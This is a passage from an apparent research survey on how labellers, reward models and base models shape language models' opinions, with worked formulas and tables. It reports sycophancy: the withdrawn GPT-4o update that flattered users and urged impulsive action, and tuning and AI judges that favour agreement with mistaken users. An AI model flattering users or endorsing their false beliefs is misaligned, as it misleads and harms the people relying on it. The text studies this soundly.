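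match = the average, over all questions, of 1 − W ÷ (N − 1)

Santurkar and colleagues helped establish this approach for language models in 2023 with OpinionQA, a set of questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. A version used in later work has 493 questions and the answers of 60 groups. They found that models' opinions differed from those of American groups about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' opinions differ on climate change. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group did not eliminate the difference. Some models tuned on human feedback leaned left, and the models poorly reflected the opinions of several groups, including people over 65 and widowed people. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses the World Values Survey to extend this kind of comparison to ten countries and eight languages.

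The wording of such a test matters, as a study of more recent models shows. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three pretrained models with their tuned versions on 59 Pew questions about economics. In one task, each model answered as an interviewed member of the public, or of a group such as Republicans, and another AI model sorted the replies into the poll's four answers. In every comparison, the pretrained model came closer than its tuned version to the real breakdown. Differences between groups were about 70 per cent as large as in the real poll for the pretrained models and about twice as large for the tuned models, which suggests that the tuned models were producing caricatures.

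In the other task, the researchers asked the models to estimate the percentages directly, and the tuned versions generally did better than the pretrained ones. The best estimates came from Claude Opus 4.6, which had no pretrained version to compare it with. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 are also good at describing groups. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), they scored about 79 to 83 per cent when predicting the direction of 382 differences between a group's answers and the national figures, with half a point for each prediction of no difference.

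A model may therefore describe Republicans' opinions accurately, exaggerate them when told to play a Republican, and lean towards Democrats when nobody mentions a party. Only the last of these is a slant in its ordinary answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues do not identify which stage of tuning narrows the range of answers.

### Whose opinions do reward models score highest?

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the survey method to reward models, which give a score to any answer and so cannot refuse a question. The study covered seven openly available models: Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, UltraRM and three from the OpenAssistant project. Elle gave each one a survey question paired with every possible answer in turn, then converted the scores into shares:

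share of answer a = exp(r_a) ÷ the sum of exp(r) over all the answers

On OpinionQA, the reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked well, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked poorly. The models ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.42 for education groups, so the finding about education is less consistent across models.

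Elle also compared reward models with PRISM's ratings of conversations with language models. The models' match with all participants ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for one of the OpenAssistant models. Scores varied more between reward models than between the groups of people they were compared with.

Some of the ranking may come from the measurement method. Suppose a reward model gives four answers the same score, so each has a 25 per cent share. The table compares this model with two invented groups.

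| | Not at all | Not very | Fairly | Very | Match with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided group | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 0.93 |
| United group | 5% | 5% | 20% | 70% | 0.65 |

The reward model favours no answer to the question, but it matches the divided group much better. If poorer respondents tend to be more evenly split than people with strong ideologies, reward models whose scores differ little would produce part of the ranking that Elle found. Grief-Albert and colleagues guard against this by checking whether a model comes closer to the poll than an even split would. By one of their two measures, the pretrained models did so in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

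Prompting barely changed which opinions the reward models favoured. Elle described a member of the target group, told the model to answer as one, or added a question and answer that stated the person's group. Most models matched the groups' opinions better without these additions. When prompted this way, Beaver and LLM-Blender were also more likely to score a stereotyped sentence above one that contradicted the stereotype. A developer therefore can't rely on describing the intended audience to correct a reward model's slant. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may respond differently.

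### What a reward model inherits from its base model

A reward model starts as a language model, so it may favour some values before it learns from any comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models from RewardBench, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3.

The researchers wrote 54 variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half asked about the best thing and half about the worst. Each reward model scored a list of one-word answers that psychologists had sorted into two categories. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships with other people.

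When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. Christian and colleagues describe the differences as medium-sized.

Both families gave communion words high scores and differed only in emphasis. The ten highest-scoring answers included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. With a second list of words, the Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher, although these results were less consistent for questions about the worst thing.

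These ten models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison alone does not show that the base model is responsible. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the underlying language models. They found the same split in the probabilities of agency and communion words in a small Gemma and a small Llama, in both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions.

The mathematics of tuning provides another comparison. Researchers can reverse the formula for the tuned model's probabilities and calculate the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama:

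implied reward = β × log(probability in Llama ÷ probability in Gemma) + a constant

Very unlikely words distort this calculation. If one model gives a word a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a trillion, the ratio is a million to one, although both models would almost never write the word. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the difference in log-probabilities by the word's average probability in the two models.

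They scored more than 85,000 words and word fragments as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. "Freedom" came first, and "Love" came second from last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### Can enough comparisons remove the difference?

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the small Gemma and Llama models, using the same comparisons and settings for both. They repeated this with different numbers of comparisons, drawn from two collections, Skywork and Unified Feedback.

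| Base models | Comparisons | Difference in agency and communion rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 13,000 to 53,000 | Remained |
| Gemma and Llama | 77,000 | Narrowed during the first third of training, then stayed |
| Gemma and Llama | 106,000 | Largely overcome |
| Qwen, compared with Gemma or Llama | About 100,000 | Remained |
| Gemma and Llama, trained by other researchers | More than 630,000 | Remained large |

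The researchers estimate that overcoming the difference between Gemma and Llama takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. HelpSteer3-Preference and MultiPref each contain fewer than that, but Meta collected far more for Llama 2. So a developer who trains on a public dataset may get a reward model with different values by choosing a different base model, even if the labellers are the same.

During training on the comparisons, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "decision". These changes made the two models more alike, but they had started so far apart that they still differed after 77,000 comparisons.

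The last row of the table is weaker evidence because those developers used a training method designed to preserve the original language model's writing ability, and that method may preserve its values too. The figure of 100,000 comes from two small models and one contrast between values, and Christian and colleagues warn that removing several biases at once may take more data.

The researchers trained their reward models from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, so some of what the reward models inherited may come from that tuning rather than from pretraining. The researchers also didn't use the reward models to tune a chatbot. In theory, the base model could influence a chatbot twice, through the reward model and through the probabilities the chatbot initially assigns to completions.

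### Slants before and after tuning

Another way to narrow down the causes is to test the same model before and after tuning. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this with seven models from companies in the United States, France and China. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably, swapped the countries' roles and reversed the order of their names, so that a preference for the first answer would not look like a preference for a country.

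Six of the seven pretrained models were close to neutral. During tuning, the three models by Western companies became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. The clearest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which showed no significant preference for or against China before tuning. Afterwards, its odds of choosing the answer that favoured China were about 18 to 1.

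However, only Qwen ended up clearly favourable to China. Six of the seven models moved in the expected direction, but that count alone could plausibly be due to chance. The language of the question also mattered. The model by the French company Mistral was unfavourable to France in English but favourable in French. This result is doubtful because the model gave only 9 per cent of its probability to the two permitted answers in English.

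The paper's title claims more than the experiment can show. Tuning may include example answers, company rules and judgements by other AI models, as well as labellers' comparisons. Bladon and Bent compared the models before and after all of this tuning, so they cannot say which part caused the change. They also acknowledge that a pretrained model may have preferences that a forced choice between two countries does not reveal.

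Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, reached a different result for policies such as immigration and welfare. They compared the opinions in the public training texts of three model families with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Every dataset contained between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Across eight policy issues, the opinions in the texts and in the models' answers correlated at 0.88, and these opinions already appeared in most models' answers before tuning.

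For one of the families, OLMo 3, the researchers could also examine the preference data. In that data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 4.5 to one, compared with 1.8 to one in the main pretraining data. Because both datasets leaned left, it is hard to tell how much the preference data added to the model's slant. A correlation across eight issues also cannot show that the texts caused the models' opinions.

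The two studies can both be right. Web pages may lean consistently towards one side on childcare or the environment, but not on which of two countries was justified in shooting down a plane. Tuning could more easily create a preference in the second case. This is conjecture, since neither study tested the same models on both kinds of question.

Tuning can also hide a slant, because a model that takes sides less often will look more balanced even if it favours the same side when it does choose. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which uses politicians' social media posts, the share of neutral answers rose after tuning from 3 to 22 per cent for a Gemma model, from 0 to 11 per cent for a Llama model and from 5 to 16 per cent for a Qwen model. The researchers suggest that this may reflect developers' efforts to make models more neutral.

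### Why a match does not identify the labellers

A model may agree with a group that had no part in its training. UltraRM, one of the reward models in Elle's study, was trained partly on UltraFeedback, whose original ratings came from GPT-4. If UltraRM's scores resemble the opinions of Southerners with little formal education, the resemblance could come from GPT-4, from the base model or from the way the measure treats evenly split groups, but not from Southern labellers judging UltraFeedback's completions.

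Different groups also share many opinions. Graduates in Manila might agree with retired people in Ohio on most questions about work and family, so a model trained on the graduates' choices would also match the retired people's opinions on those questions. Labellers who follow a company's rules may make choices that reflect little of their own opinions. If no prompt mentioned gun control, a model's answer about it must depend on what it learned elsewhere, or on how it generalised from labellers' choices about other subjects.

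Labellers' choices can cause a model's slant even when the model's answers differ widely from the opinions those labellers give in a survey, because tuning can exaggerate a majority's preference.

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to infer the cause of a slant from finished models. It compared four models with people who had rated texts for hate speech, violence and similar qualities, and found that all four models differed from certain demographic groups in similar ways. The researchers suggest that the shared cause is probably pretraining data, because the models came from two families and varied in size. But all four models were instruction-tuned, so similar tuning could also explain the result. Testing the pretrained versions would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

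### An experiment that would separate the causes

A researcher could isolate the labellers' influence by having two pools of labellers judge the same pairs of completions under the same instructions, then tuning a copy of the same base model on each pool's choices in the same way. The pairs would have to come from a fixed set, because if each model wrote new completions during training, the pools would soon be judging different texts.

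The researcher would also tune two models, each on a random half of one pool. The evidence for an effect of the pool is convincing only if models from different pools differ by more than these two do. Repeating each training run would show how much of the variation comes from chance in training.

Varying the base model and the instructions as well would show how the causes interact. The invented results below are the percentages of replies that recommend university.

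| Base model | Instructions to labellers | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Difference between pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Brief | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| X | Detailed | 62% | 58% | 4 points |
| Y | Brief | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| Y | Detailed | 47% | 43% | 4 points |

Changing the base model shifts every result by 15 points. Changing the pool of labellers shifts results by 20 points under brief instructions but by only 4 under detailed ones, so detailed instructions greatly reduce the labellers' influence. A researcher who looked only at averages would miss this effect, because the average is 52.5 per cent under both kinds of instruction.

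Existing studies each cover part of this design. Ali and colleagues tuned models on different people's ratings, Christian and colleagues changed the base model while keeping the comparisons fixed, and Röttger and colleagues changed the instructions but did not train chatbots on the resulting labels. Because these studies used different tasks and measures, their results cannot be combined to calculate what percentage of a model's slant comes from each cause.

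Even the full experiment would not give a percentage that applies to every model. If the two pools have similar opinions, swapping them will make little difference, and the base model will seem more important. If the researcher uses 10,000 comparisons instead of a million, the base model will probably keep more of its original values. To find out how much its own labellers matter, a developer would therefore have to test the pools, instructions and amounts of data it might realistically use.

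## What changes when users or AI models supply the labels?

Users who label a model's answers select themselves by clicking a button or casting a vote, so the developer cannot screen them with a test. When an AI model supplies the labels, the developer chooses that model and writes its instructions, but the model's own training also affects which answers it favours.

### Who labels now?

According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. He puts a small contract at about $500,000 and says developers can spend millions. Companies also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Many newcomers avoid this expense by using AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

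| Labellers | Who decides that they label | What they typically judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hired generalists | The developer or a labelling company | Completions for everyday prompts, under written instructions |
| Paid specialists | The developer, often by qualification | Difficult work in their own field |
| Users | The users themselves | Answers to their own messages |
| AI models | The developer, who picks the model and writes its instructions | Any completions the developer supplies |

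Developers do not disclose how much each group contributes, and Chalkidis found that some developers published nothing about labellers for their 2025 models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and safe and whether users like them. It does not give the signals' weights or identify who or what supplies each one.

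### How users select themselves

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A click rates a single completion, so it doesn't fit the usual reward-model loss, which compares a chosen completion with a rejected one. Developers can use methods designed for single ratings, or add the clicks as a separate reward signal. Some applications also show users two answers and ask which is better. Lambert notes that companies may use these choices for training or only to evaluate their models.

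Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their business plans, and it praises every plan. Half are pleased, and half would have preferred criticism. If 6 per cent of the pleased users click thumbs-up and 1 per cent of the others click thumbs-down, the developer receives 30 positive votes and 5 negative ones. Approval appears to be 86 per cent, although only half the users were satisfied. Collecting more votes would not correct this figure if the two groups kept voting at different rates.

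Users also rate advice before they know how it will turn out. Someone who gives a thumbs-up because they enjoyed a response's praise for their plan may lose money on that plan a year later, but the rating stays in the data.

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors send a message, compare answers from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Voters judge answers to their own messages, but they are all people who chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots.

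### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's written instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

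The OpenAI update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

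For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while the extra user signal gives the honest answer 0 and the flattering one 1.5.

| Weight of user signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The main signal hasn't changed, but training now favours flattery once the user signal has a weight above two thirds.

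Before release, some expert testers thought the updated model felt slightly off, although they did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. Automatic tests generally looked good, and OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. As with Ziegler and colleagues' summariser, people with much the same preferences had supplied part of the training signal and then helped to judge the result.

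OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its later account says more cautiously that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI did not publish a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the user signal, so the incident does not show how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

### Do labellers prefer agreement?

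Hired labellers can favour agreeable answers too. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two completions in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected labellers' choices:

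P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3 per cent of choices on pairs kept out of the analysis, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer labellers chose, though not always the strongest. Labellers also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, so the incentive the data gave models to agree with users was modest and one of many.

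In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Five crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, compared each pair of answers, one that agreed persuasively with the user and one that explained the mistake. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer higher in almost half of the hardest cases. When the truthful answer stated that the user was wrong without explaining why, the same reward model scored the agreeable answer higher 95 per cent of the time.

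The agreeable answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts at each one. The experiment therefore shows that labellers and reward models can favour persuasive falsehoods, but not how often they do so in ordinary data.

Agreeing with a user can be appropriate, since the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to judge both whether a user's claim was sound and how far each answer supported it. They did this for Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF, which contains Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons. The AI model's judgements about inappropriate agreement matched people's on about 92 per cent of test items.

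The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Disputed moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Mistaken moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

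In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the overall preference for agreeable answers came from cases where the user was right. These results weaken the idea that labellers simply like flattery, but Arena's voters favoured agreeable answers most strongly when users made mistaken moral claims.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the same people write the prompts and label the answers. They reason that a labeller who shares the user's misconception will prefer an answer that repeats it, and a labeller who is also the user always shares it. The Arena result fits this conjecture but doesn't test it, because the datasets also differ in their labellers, prompts, instructions and the models that wrote the answers.

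If labellers share a preference for agreement, comparing their labels may not reveal it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same point about biases that come from working conditions. If a tiring task leads everyone to choose the more soothing answer, their labels will match and pass the usual quality checks.

### How tuning amplifies a preference for agreement

Tuning can make a model agree with mistaken users more often even if the reward model gives corrections higher scores on average. Shapira and colleagues show that the effect of tuning also depends on whether a few agreeable answers have very high scores.

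Let q be the original model's probability of agreeing with a user's false belief. For a fully optimised policy,

tuned probability of agreeing = q × M_agree ÷ (q × M_agree + (1 − q) × M_correct)

M_agree is the average of exp(reward ÷ β) over the original model's agreeable answers, and M_correct is the same average over its corrections. A smaller β means stronger tuning.

Suppose the original model agrees half the time. Every correction earns a reward of 0.5. Of the agreeable answers, 95 per cent earn 0 and 5 per cent, perhaps the most charming ones, earn 2, so the average reward for agreeing is only 0.1.

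| β | Tuned model agrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% |

Light tuning makes the model agree with users less, because answers that correct the user score higher on average. Strong tuning increases agreement because it favours the few highest-scoring answers, all of which agree with the user. A developer who checked only the average rewards would expect strong tuning to reduce agreement too.

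Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that accepted the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeable answers received a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

The researchers then sampled several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less common on the others. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects with Claude 2's reward model. Choosing from more answers made the model less likely to accept a user's wrong answer, for example, but reinforcement learning made its feedback on arguments more sycophantic.

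Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to keep tuning from making such answers more common. This requires a program that can reliably recognise these answers, and Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of tuning.

### How an AI model labels a pair

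*Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) introduced a method for replacing some human labels with AI judgements. The "constitution" is a list of written principles. The developer gives a language model a prompt, two completions and a principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. The model picks a completion, and the developer uses that choice to train a reward model, just as with a human label. If the language model gives one completion an 80 per cent probability of being better, the developer can record that completion as chosen or keep the 80 per cent as a measure of confidence.

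Developers can use AI labels for one criterion and human labels for another. Sharma and colleagues report that the reward model for Claude 2 was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

This method makes the criterion easier to inspect, because anyone who has the list of principles can read it. A developer can also change a principle and have the same model relabel every pair. But a principle such as "choose the more respectful answer" still needs interpretation, and the judging model's interpretation depends on its pretraining and tuning, including tuning on earlier labellers' choices.

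*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Schäfer and colleagues that models' default judgements leaned towards the views of white and younger people. It also cites evidence that models tend to favour options near the start of a list, so a developer who uses a model as a labeller should show it each pair in both orders.

A judge may also favour its own completions or those of a closely related model, perhaps because the wording is familiar. A developer could test for this by having the judge choose between its own completions and another model's, using pairs on which human labellers split evenly. If the judge picks its own completion in 70 per cent of these pairs, training on its labels would lead the tuned model to imitate the judge, even where people have no overall preference.

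Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a judge's written criteria can encourage sycophancy by accident. They searched 3,602 values, such as empathy, for 20 that were likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. Claude Opus wrote a marking scheme for each value in response to a request that did not mention sycophancy. Under the scheme for social harmony, the judge should favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

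The researchers also wrote an opposite scheme for each value. They used an AI judge with each scheme to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by group relative policy optimization. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained on the opposites. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to almost 3. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 points.

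The result doesn't show how common this problem is, because the researchers had searched for values likely to cause it. For 20 values chosen at random, some gaps were in the opposite direction. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that AI feedback avoids labellers' preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports supervision by explicit rules or models, which could avoid inheriting human biases. That may work for a rule such as "correct false claims", but a rule such as "be supportive" can bring the problem back.

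### Can a model stand in for a demographic group?

A developer with too few labellers from a group might ask a model to answer as a member of that group. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested this with five datasets that record people's traits and their judgements of texts. They asked five open models, with between 3 billion and 12 billion parameters, how a person with particular traits would judge the texts. They tried every combination of the traits recorded in the datasets, and also had each model judge the texts with no traits in the prompt.

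Weighted Cohen's kappa measures agreement with people's answers on four of the tasks, and the emotions task uses the percentage of correct answers. The table shows how many of the five models did better than they had without any traits.

| What the model judged | Traits available | Better with at least one combination | Better with all traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Sentiment | 9 | 3 | 0 |
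| Politeness | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Offensiveness | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Emotion | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Some of these improvements were tiny. On toxicity, for example, describing all eight traits raised Gemma's kappa from 0.230 to 0.231. Qwen's kappa rose from 0.157 to 0.240 with all eight traits and to 0.294 with only age, LGBTQ status and the importance of religion. Mistral's rose from 0.276 to a high of 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation, but fell slightly below 0.276 with all eight traits.

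Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that one to three informative traits usually work best and that using the full set never helps. There are exceptions to the one-to-three pattern, such as DeepSeek's best result on sentiment, which used five traits. The full set also sometimes beats using no traits, so the claim that it never helps is true only when it is compared with the best smaller set.

Chance may also favour the smaller sets. Eight traits give 92 sets of one to three traits, but only one set of all eight. The best of 92 results will usually look better than a single result, even if the number of traits makes no difference, so a developer would need to check a winning set on new labels.

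Kamruzzaman and colleagues also found that the traits that best explained differences between people did not reliably improve the models' predictions. They suggest that a trait is harder to use when its groups respond to the same words in opposite ways. In the sentiment data, for example, words that pushed women's ratings in one direction tended to push men's the other way. But each prompt named a single gender, so a model that had learned this difference could have used it. The models may not have learned how women and men judge such texts. Kamruzzaman and colleagues' explanation also rests on limited evidence, because two of the datasets had only five traits to compare.

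The largest gain may have come from asking the model to imagine a person, rather than from that person's demographic traits. Adding a person's age raised Mistral's accuracy at identifying emotions from 48 to 61 per cent, although more than four fifths of the people in that dataset were between 18 and 25. Each of the other six traits, even the father's occupation, raised accuracy to at least 56 per cent. Asking how "a person" would respond, without describing them, would test this explanation.

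Human labellers often disagreed with one another in the same toxicity dataset, so a model that has low agreement with a person's labels is not necessarily a poor substitute. The models tested were also small, and larger ones may imitate groups better.

A model that accurately imitated a group's members could still do only some of what they do as labellers. In Coyne's terms, it might supply evidence about what members of a religious minority find insulting, but it could not exercise their authority to decide how a system should treat them. Its evidence may also be out of date. If members come to find a word insulting after the model's training data ends, the model may keep labelling it harmless until the developer asks the members themselves.

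## How can a model be made less dependent on a small labeller pool?

A developer can recruit a wider range of labellers, keep their disagreements in the dataset, give some labellers more weight, train a model that adapts to different groups, or ask the public about the rules that labellers apply. All of these remedies still require someone, usually the developer, to decide whose preferences count.

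### Recruiting more widely

Community Alignment is a public preference dataset from Meta that contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected it during two periods in 2025 and describe the process in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A labelling company hired the participants and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

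HelpSteer3-Preference had more labellers, from more countries, but they followed guidelines for each type of task. Zhang and colleagues told participants to "rely solely on your own opinion" and to ignore what the company or anyone else might value. Participants chose the best of four completions at each turn of a conversation. Conversations began with either a prompt from the researchers or the participant's own message about something important to them, such as work, religion or politics. The median participant made 67 comparisons over 26 conversations, compared with six conversations in PRISM.

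The screening tested attention instead of agreement. Each participant did ten practice tasks, and 9.4 per cent of all practice tasks were traps in which only one completion answered the prompt. For example, a request for a school science essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and some text about a Mediterranean cruise. Anyone who failed two traps had to leave. Auditors also read a sample of participants' written reasons for their choices, and the researchers removed people whose reasons were repeatedly poor or seemed to come from an AI model. They removed more than 350 people in total.

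A labeller with unusual values can pass such a test, because any attentive person would choose the essay. But participants had to write their reasons in English so that the auditors could check them. Zhang and colleagues warn that the dataset may therefore not represent places or groups that speak no English.

The researchers wanted participants in each country to match that country's generative AI users in age, gender, education and ethnicity. They fell well short, as the table suggests. Its last two columns leave out centrists and the many people who gave no political position.

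| Country | Participants | Aged 18–34 | Men | No education beyond secondary school | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,192 | 74% | 69% | 15% | 18% | 18% |
| Brazil | 703 | 51% | 56% | 17% | 36% | 20% |
| United States | 672 | 42% | 55% | 8% | 33% | 17% |
| Italy | 531 | 48% | 56% | 16% | 27% | 9% |
| France | 505 | 45% | 50% | 7% | 26% | 16% |

People over 55 had so much trouble with the labelling software that they needed help by video call, and many of their annotations arrived late or incomplete. The second round of collection targeted groups that the first had missed. The researchers then selected a subset of 2,215 people that is roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, so a developer who wants that balance has to discard nearly two fifths of the participants. It is still not balanced by education or politics.

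### High agreement or a representative pool

Developers often treat a high agreement rate as a sign of good labels, but recruiting people with different values usually lowers it. Suppose all labellers make the same choice on 70 per cent of pairs, while on the other 30 per cent a majority and a minority always choose opposite completions. If the minority makes up a share s of a large pool, two randomly chosen labellers agree at a rate of

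agreement = 1 − 0.3 × 2s(1 − s)

| Minority's share of the pool | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 21% | 90% |
| 30% | 87% |
| 50% | 85% |

Although every labeller in this example is careful and consistent, a contract that required 90 per cent agreement would limit the minority to about a fifth of the pool. The labelling company could meet the target most easily by hiring more people like those it already had.

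High agreement is a sensible aim when a question has a correct answer, such as whether a summary gets somebody's name wrong. When the answer depends on values, a developer can check labellers without penalising dissent by using attention tests or showing them the same pair again after a few days. It can also measure agreement within each group. In the example, agreement is 100 per cent within both the majority and the minority, so the developer could conclude that careless work is not the problem. If agreement were low within every group, unclear instructions or carelessness would be more likely causes. These checks require extra labels, and the last one works only if the developer knows which groups matter.

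### Completions that differ in their values

Labellers in a diverse pool cannot express their differences if all the completions share the same values, as in the earlier example about caring for a parent. Zhang and colleagues give the case of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, but the model may offer only secular ones.

To find out how common this problem is, the researchers had the polling company YouGov survey a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, and picked one of four answers to each. Three answers differed in their values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. Most prompts used one of two contrasts from research on the World Values Survey. One sets traditional and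 religious values against secular and rational ones. The other sets "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, against "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

Most people's average choices were near the middle of both contrasts, but in every country a substantial number favoured each of the four combinations. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expression side and matched only 41 per cent of people's scores. Even that figure overstates the match, because it counts everyone at least as secular and as focused on self-expression as the lowest-scoring models, including people who scored higher on these values than any model.

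Sampling more answers in the usual way did little to widen the range of values. Among sets of four answers from one model, an average of only 15 per cent included at least one answer expressing traditional values, and 30 per cent included at least one expressing survival values. Making the models' choice of words more random did not reliably help either.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". The figures rose to 60 per cent for traditional values and 53 per cent for survival values.

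They then tested whether the variety helped models learn. They took prompts from PRISM and paired them with completions from three sources. GPT-4o acted as the labeller and always chose the completion closest to a particular value, such as traditional values. The researchers tuned Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o judged whether the tuned model or the original expressed that value more. The table shows how often the tuned model won for the 8-billion-parameter version, trained by imitation and then by DPO. A result of 50 per cent means tuning made no difference.

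| Value the labeller favoured | One model, answers sampled separately | PRISM's answers from 21 models | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular and rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

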